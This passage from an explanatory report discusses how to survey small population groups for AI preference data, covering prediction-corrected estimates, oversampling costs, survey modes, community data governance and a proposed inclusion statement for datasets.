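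Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use a method that relies less on the model being right. It predicts the answers of everyone in a large file such as a census, then corrects the average using people whose real answers are known:

estimate = average prediction for the whole group + average of (real answer − predicted answer) among respondents

Suppose the model predicts 60% approval for M as a whole and 65% for the twelve raters, whose real approval is 75%. The prediction for the raters is 10 percentage points too low, so the estimate for M is 60% + 10% = 70%. On average, this correction removes the model's bias.

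The gain in precision is small. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a sample of n people has an effective size of n ÷ (1 − R²). With an R² of 0.10, M's twelve raters would count as about 13. Across 83 questions from two large US surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7% to 12% for conventional prediction models trained on survey data, and smaller gains for language models. The method requires the respondents and the larger file to represent the same population. M's twelve raters represent only the quarter of M that could join the panel, so the correction could be wrong for the rest. If the panel had no members of M, the company could not calculate a correction and would be left with the model's 60%.

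## Collecting more data from small groups and reporting who is missing

To check or correct a simulation of group M, the company can oversample the group, then weight its members down in the national result. Suppose the company replaces its twelve raters from M with 200 randomly chosen members and keeps its 1,988 other raters. M is then 9.1% of the sample, so each member counts as about a fifth of a person:

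weight for M = 0.02 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 0.22

M still has 2% of the influence on national figures, but the standard error of its own estimate falls to about 3 points.

### The cost of finding members

Finding 100 members of M through the existing channel would take about 16,900 raters. At $10 per rater, the extra 14,900 would cost $149,000 and add about 88 members of M, at nearly $1,700 each.

Asking people whether they belong to M before hiring them would save most of this money. At 50 cents per answer, the company would spend about $84 to find each member. But it would still miss the three-quarters of M who cannot join the panel. A separate channel, such as interviewers who speak M's language, could reach them and would usually cost much less than enlarging the whole panel. This works best where M's members live close together or an organisation is already in touch with them.

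Finding a scattered group takes a lot of effort. NORC built a separate panel for Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, partly because its general panel does not cover households where no adult speaks English or Spanish well. NORC's *Amplify Monthly Survey March 2026* (2026) describes a pilot that aimed to recruit 150 households from 30,000 addresses, even though NORC had used consumer data to predict where these groups lived. The March survey was entirely online, was available in English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese and Korean, and paid $3 or $5. Of 4,594 people invited, 1,228 completed it. Unequal weights made their answers about as informative as 474 from a simple random sample.

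### Dividing a fixed budget

If the company can afford only 2,000 interviews, every extra interview with M means one fewer with everyone else. These are the standard errors for an evenly split question:

| Interviews with M | Interviews with everyone else | Standard error for M | National standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (proportional) | 1,960 | 7.9 points | 1.12 points |
| 100 | 1,900 | 5.0 points | 1.13 points |
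| 250 | 1,750 | 3.2 points | 1.17 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.55 points |

The first few hundred interviews with M greatly improve the estimate for M and barely affect the national one. Giving M half the interviews would be wasteful unless the company mainly wanted to compare M with everyone else.

Interviews with M may also cost more. To take this into account, the company can decide how much M's error matters compared with the national error, and minimise:

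national squared error + k × M's squared error

The best division is the one where an extra dollar would reduce this total equally whichever group it went to. If answers vary equally in both groups, this gives:

interviews with M ÷ interviews with everyone else = (√(0.02² + k) ÷ 0.98) × √(cost per other interview ÷ cost per interview with M)

Suppose k is 0.02, the same as M's population share, and interviews cost $30 with M and $10 with everyone else. A budget of $20,000 then pays for 134 interviews with M and 1,598 with everyone else. The standard errors are 4.3 points for M and 1.23 for the country. A proportional sample at the same cost would have standard errors of 8.1 points for M and 1.14 for the country.

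The choice of k is a judgment about which groups' errors matter, so the company should publish it. The company can't oversample all 50 groups at once, because 2,000 interviews divided equally would give each group only 40. It could oversample different groups each year and use small-area estimation for the rest.

### Oversamples in Britain and the United States

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents that oversampled Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. In the survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a programme that also funded research led by community organisations.

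The institute wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority ethnic group. It got 433 Asian respondents but only 198 Black respondents, because the panel had 353 Black members to invite. The institute had compared nine survey providers before choosing the one that ran this panel. The broad ethnic categories also hide differences within each group, for example between Bangladeshi and Chinese people.

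The size of an oversample can depend on how researchers define the group. Foxworth, Ellenwood and Evans (2025), in *Surveying Native Americans*, describe an American post-election survey, the CMPS, in which 1,332 respondents identified as Native American. Only 916 gave it as their primary race or ethnicity, and 774 said they had chosen it in the 2020 census. Many did not know which tribe their family came from. The survey did not ask whether they were enrolled citizens of a tribe, so researchers cannot use it to estimate what tribal citizens think.

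### Reaching people by voice

Spoken surveys can include people who cannot read. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 women in rural India ten questions, some about contraception and menstruation. On average, women answered 46% of the questions when a volunteer read them from paper, 51% on a web form and 74% in a basic automated phone call. They answered 89% when an AI voice used local forms of address and responded with phrases such as "I understand". Local health workers helped choose the voice and wording.

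Maurya did not assign the women to methods at random or check whether their answers were accurate. The study also had no approval from an ethics board. The women did not know they were talking to an AI, and the company should tell people this, even if some then hang up.

Automated calls can also fail badly. In a study of 12,017 people who had received help from a charity, *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* found that automated calls had a completion rate 91% lower than interviewers' calls and cost 88 times as much per completed interview. Some people distrusted the calls or did not want to use up their phone credit. In Maurya's study, local volunteers helped every participant, which may explain much of the difference. IPA's *Remote Data Collection Modes* (2020), a review by a research charity, had listed automated calls as the least expensive of three methods, at $4.86 per completed survey,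 compared with $7.75 by text message and $11.97 by interviewer call. Because published costs vary so much, the company should run a small pilot before relying on them.

An in-person interview costs about three times as much as a phone interview, according to Collins, Glazerman and Wuyts (2025) in *Survey Mode Effects on Financial and Livelihood Outcomes*. In their experiment with 1,333 people in Uganda, the response rate was 10 percentage points higher in person. Preliminary results suggest that people interviewed in person also reported less food insecurity and more saving. Markhof, Wollburg and colleagues also found consistent differences between phone and in-person answers in rural Nigeria (*The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality*).

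These differences complicate oversampling. If the company interviews M in person and everyone else online, some of the gap between their answers may come from the survey method. Interviewing a random sample of people outside M in person too would show how large this effect is.

Researchers can also combine phone and in-person surveys. Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues (2026), in *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys*, describe more than 200,000 phone interviews in six African countries alongside in-person surveys. They conclude that the combination costs substantially less per interview than in-person surveys alone. Some respondents dropped out over time, but this did not cause significant bias.

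### Working with community organisations

M's members may be more willing to answer if they hear about the project from someone they trust. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) reviews how AI projects recruit participants and finds that some work through institutions that already serve marginalised communities. A dataset's name doesn't reliably show whether its builders did this. For example, Zhang and colleagues hired all the raters for Community Alignment through a data-labelling platform.

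Samiksha, an Indian project, consulted community organisations before collecting any data. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five health organisations advised on what people ask chatbots and how to judge the answers. Fifteen paid workers then wrote questions and rated answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, for 10 rupees per question and 20 per rating. The project later grew to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations, according to *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a post by CIP, one of the project's partners.

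The pilot's 15 workers were all between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had been to university. The organisations may have known what older or offline people needed, but no older or offline people rated the answers.

Some projects ask one person to speak for a community. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes paid contracts with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation chose a lead, who worked with members to collect 400 photographs showing how they wanted to be represented. The leads then rated AI-generated images, about 300 for each community. One Kenyan lead had first consulted more than 50 blind and partially sighted people over three months.

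The researchers trained a small model on each lead's ratings. On new images, the models' scores had rank correlations of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 with the leads' ratings, while an untrained model's correlations were about zero. So a few hundred ratings were enough to be useful. But one person's ratings cannot show how much a community disagrees, and one lead who rated again six months later agreed only moderately with their earlier ratings.

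### Burden, privacy and the right to refuse

Oversampling places a heavier burden on small communities. A panel of 2,000 includes one adult in 500, but an oversample of 200 includes one member of M in 100. If ten companies each did this, they would need up to a tenth of M. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports that Vermont's health department does not expect to repeat its oversamples of people of colour, partly because this group makes up only about 10% of adults and risks being surveyed too often. The department had also just lost $7 million in federal funding. Companies could reduce the burden by sharing one survey that pays participants well, provided participants agree to the sharing.

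Privacy is also harder to protect, because someone who knows a member of M can be more confident that that member is in the data. The company can limit this risk by publishing only results for M as a whole and restricting access to individual answers.

A community may also object to outsiders controlling its data at all. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the CARE principles in 2019, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). As Foxworth and colleagues describe them, the four principles are:

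- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples develop, use and benefit from the research and data.
- **Authority to control:** they have the right to govern the data.
- **Responsibility:** the work strengthens the community's own capacity.
- **Ethics:** the research reflects Indigenous values and ethics.

The OCAP principles, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, require that communities own, control, access and possess their data, as *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains. Many Native nations in the United States have review boards that approve or reject research.

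These principles can conflict with open data, which researchers value because others can check it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fully open collection can still violate a community's collective authority. *IKTRACE* mentions a dictionary project for Algonquian languages that demanded the deletion of improperly extracted data from AI repositories. Deleting a file does not remove its influence from models already trained on it, so a community needs to agree to the terms before training begins.

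Under group control, leaders may not speak for everyone. Some members of M might want to take part even if its main organisation refuses. Requiring both the organisation's agreement and each person's consent would protect the group but also let leaders silence dissenters. The company could ask several organisations and publish any refusal. It should not respond to a refusal by publishing a model's estimate of M's views, because that would bypass the group's decision.

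### Whether an estimate can replace being asked

The case for estimation rests partly on its low cost. *MetaPersona* (2026) describes a way to build simulated populations of any size for less than $0.50 per task. Surveys involve estimation too, since 200 interviews leave 19,800 members of M unasked. If a model predicted M's average answer just as accurately, paying for interviews could seem unnecessary.

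*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) identifies what the two sides disagree about, which is the role of raters. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have the authority to decide how a system should behave. A more accurate source can replace M's answers if they are only evidence, but a prediction cannot replace them if M's members have authority, just as an accurate opinion poll cannot replace an election.

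Coyne thinks raters hired by a company have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the people they speak for and the company agrees to be guided by them. M's twelve raters meet neither condition. An oversample could meet the first, but its members would still be choosing between replies the company wrote.

*MetaPersona* itself warns against using simulations to replace engagement with affected communities on consequential decisions, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) argues against substituting simulations for the public in policy. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) opposes simulating populations without their participation. It calls for communities to help decide what a simulation covers and to have a formal chance to contest the results.

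That would be a lot to require for every question about chatbot style. Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each aspect of a system. The company could use estimates to look for subjects on which the chatbot probably serves M badly. If grief is one of them, the company should ask M's members what kinds of reply they want before it changes the chatbot.

### An inclusion statement

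Whatever the company collects, it should publish a one-page inclusion statement with its dataset. For the original panel, it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All 1,000,000 adults in the country, of whom 20,000 belong to M |
| Losses among M | 10,000 offline; 5,000 online but unable to read the instructions; 12 of the remaining 5,000 took part |
| Losses among everyone else | 98,000 offline; 44,100 online but unable to read the instructions; 1,988 of the remaining 837,900 took part |
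| Thresholds and reasons | Internet access, because raters use a website. Reading the language, because the company did not translate the instructions. At least 100 respondents for separate results, because the margin of error at that size is already about 10 points |
| Merged categories | None in the data file; published tables include M only in the national total |
| Weighting | Each rater from M counts 3.33 times in national results |
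| Groups estimated | M's approval of the reply about consulting parents: 58%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 74%. This comes from a Fay–Herriot model with 32% of the weight on M's own raters. The interval does not allow for differences between members who could and could not join |
| Groups absent | 157,100 adults who are offline or cannot read the instructions; 9.5% of them belong to M |
| Consultation | None with organisations that represent M |

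M makes up 2% of adults but 9.5% of the people the first two thresholds exclude. Readers could not learn this from a description of the raters alone.

Existing documentation formats mostly describe the people who are in the dataset. *Data statements* for language datasets cover the language and the demographics of the speakers and annotators, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The company could complete these fields accurately without mentioning that three-quarters of M could not join. *Datasheets*, a longer questionnaire for dataset builders, come closer to reporting who is missing because they ask whether a sample represents a larger set. But a builder can answer "no" without saying how many people are missing from each group.

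Builders also leave out information that these formats request. The data statement in *Did they answer?* (2021) gives "No information was collected" for the annotators' age, gender, race and first language. This is still useful, because readers learn that they cannot check or correct the annotators' demographic balance. Builders should likewise write "unknown" in an inclusion statement where they have no figure.

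*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what 1,603 papers on language technology reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers described recruitment for 90% of the tasks, but annotators' language proficiency for only 24%. A major group of conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence that it substantially improved reporting. A template for inclusion statements may therefore achieve little unless conferences, funders or customers refuse datasets that lack such a statement.
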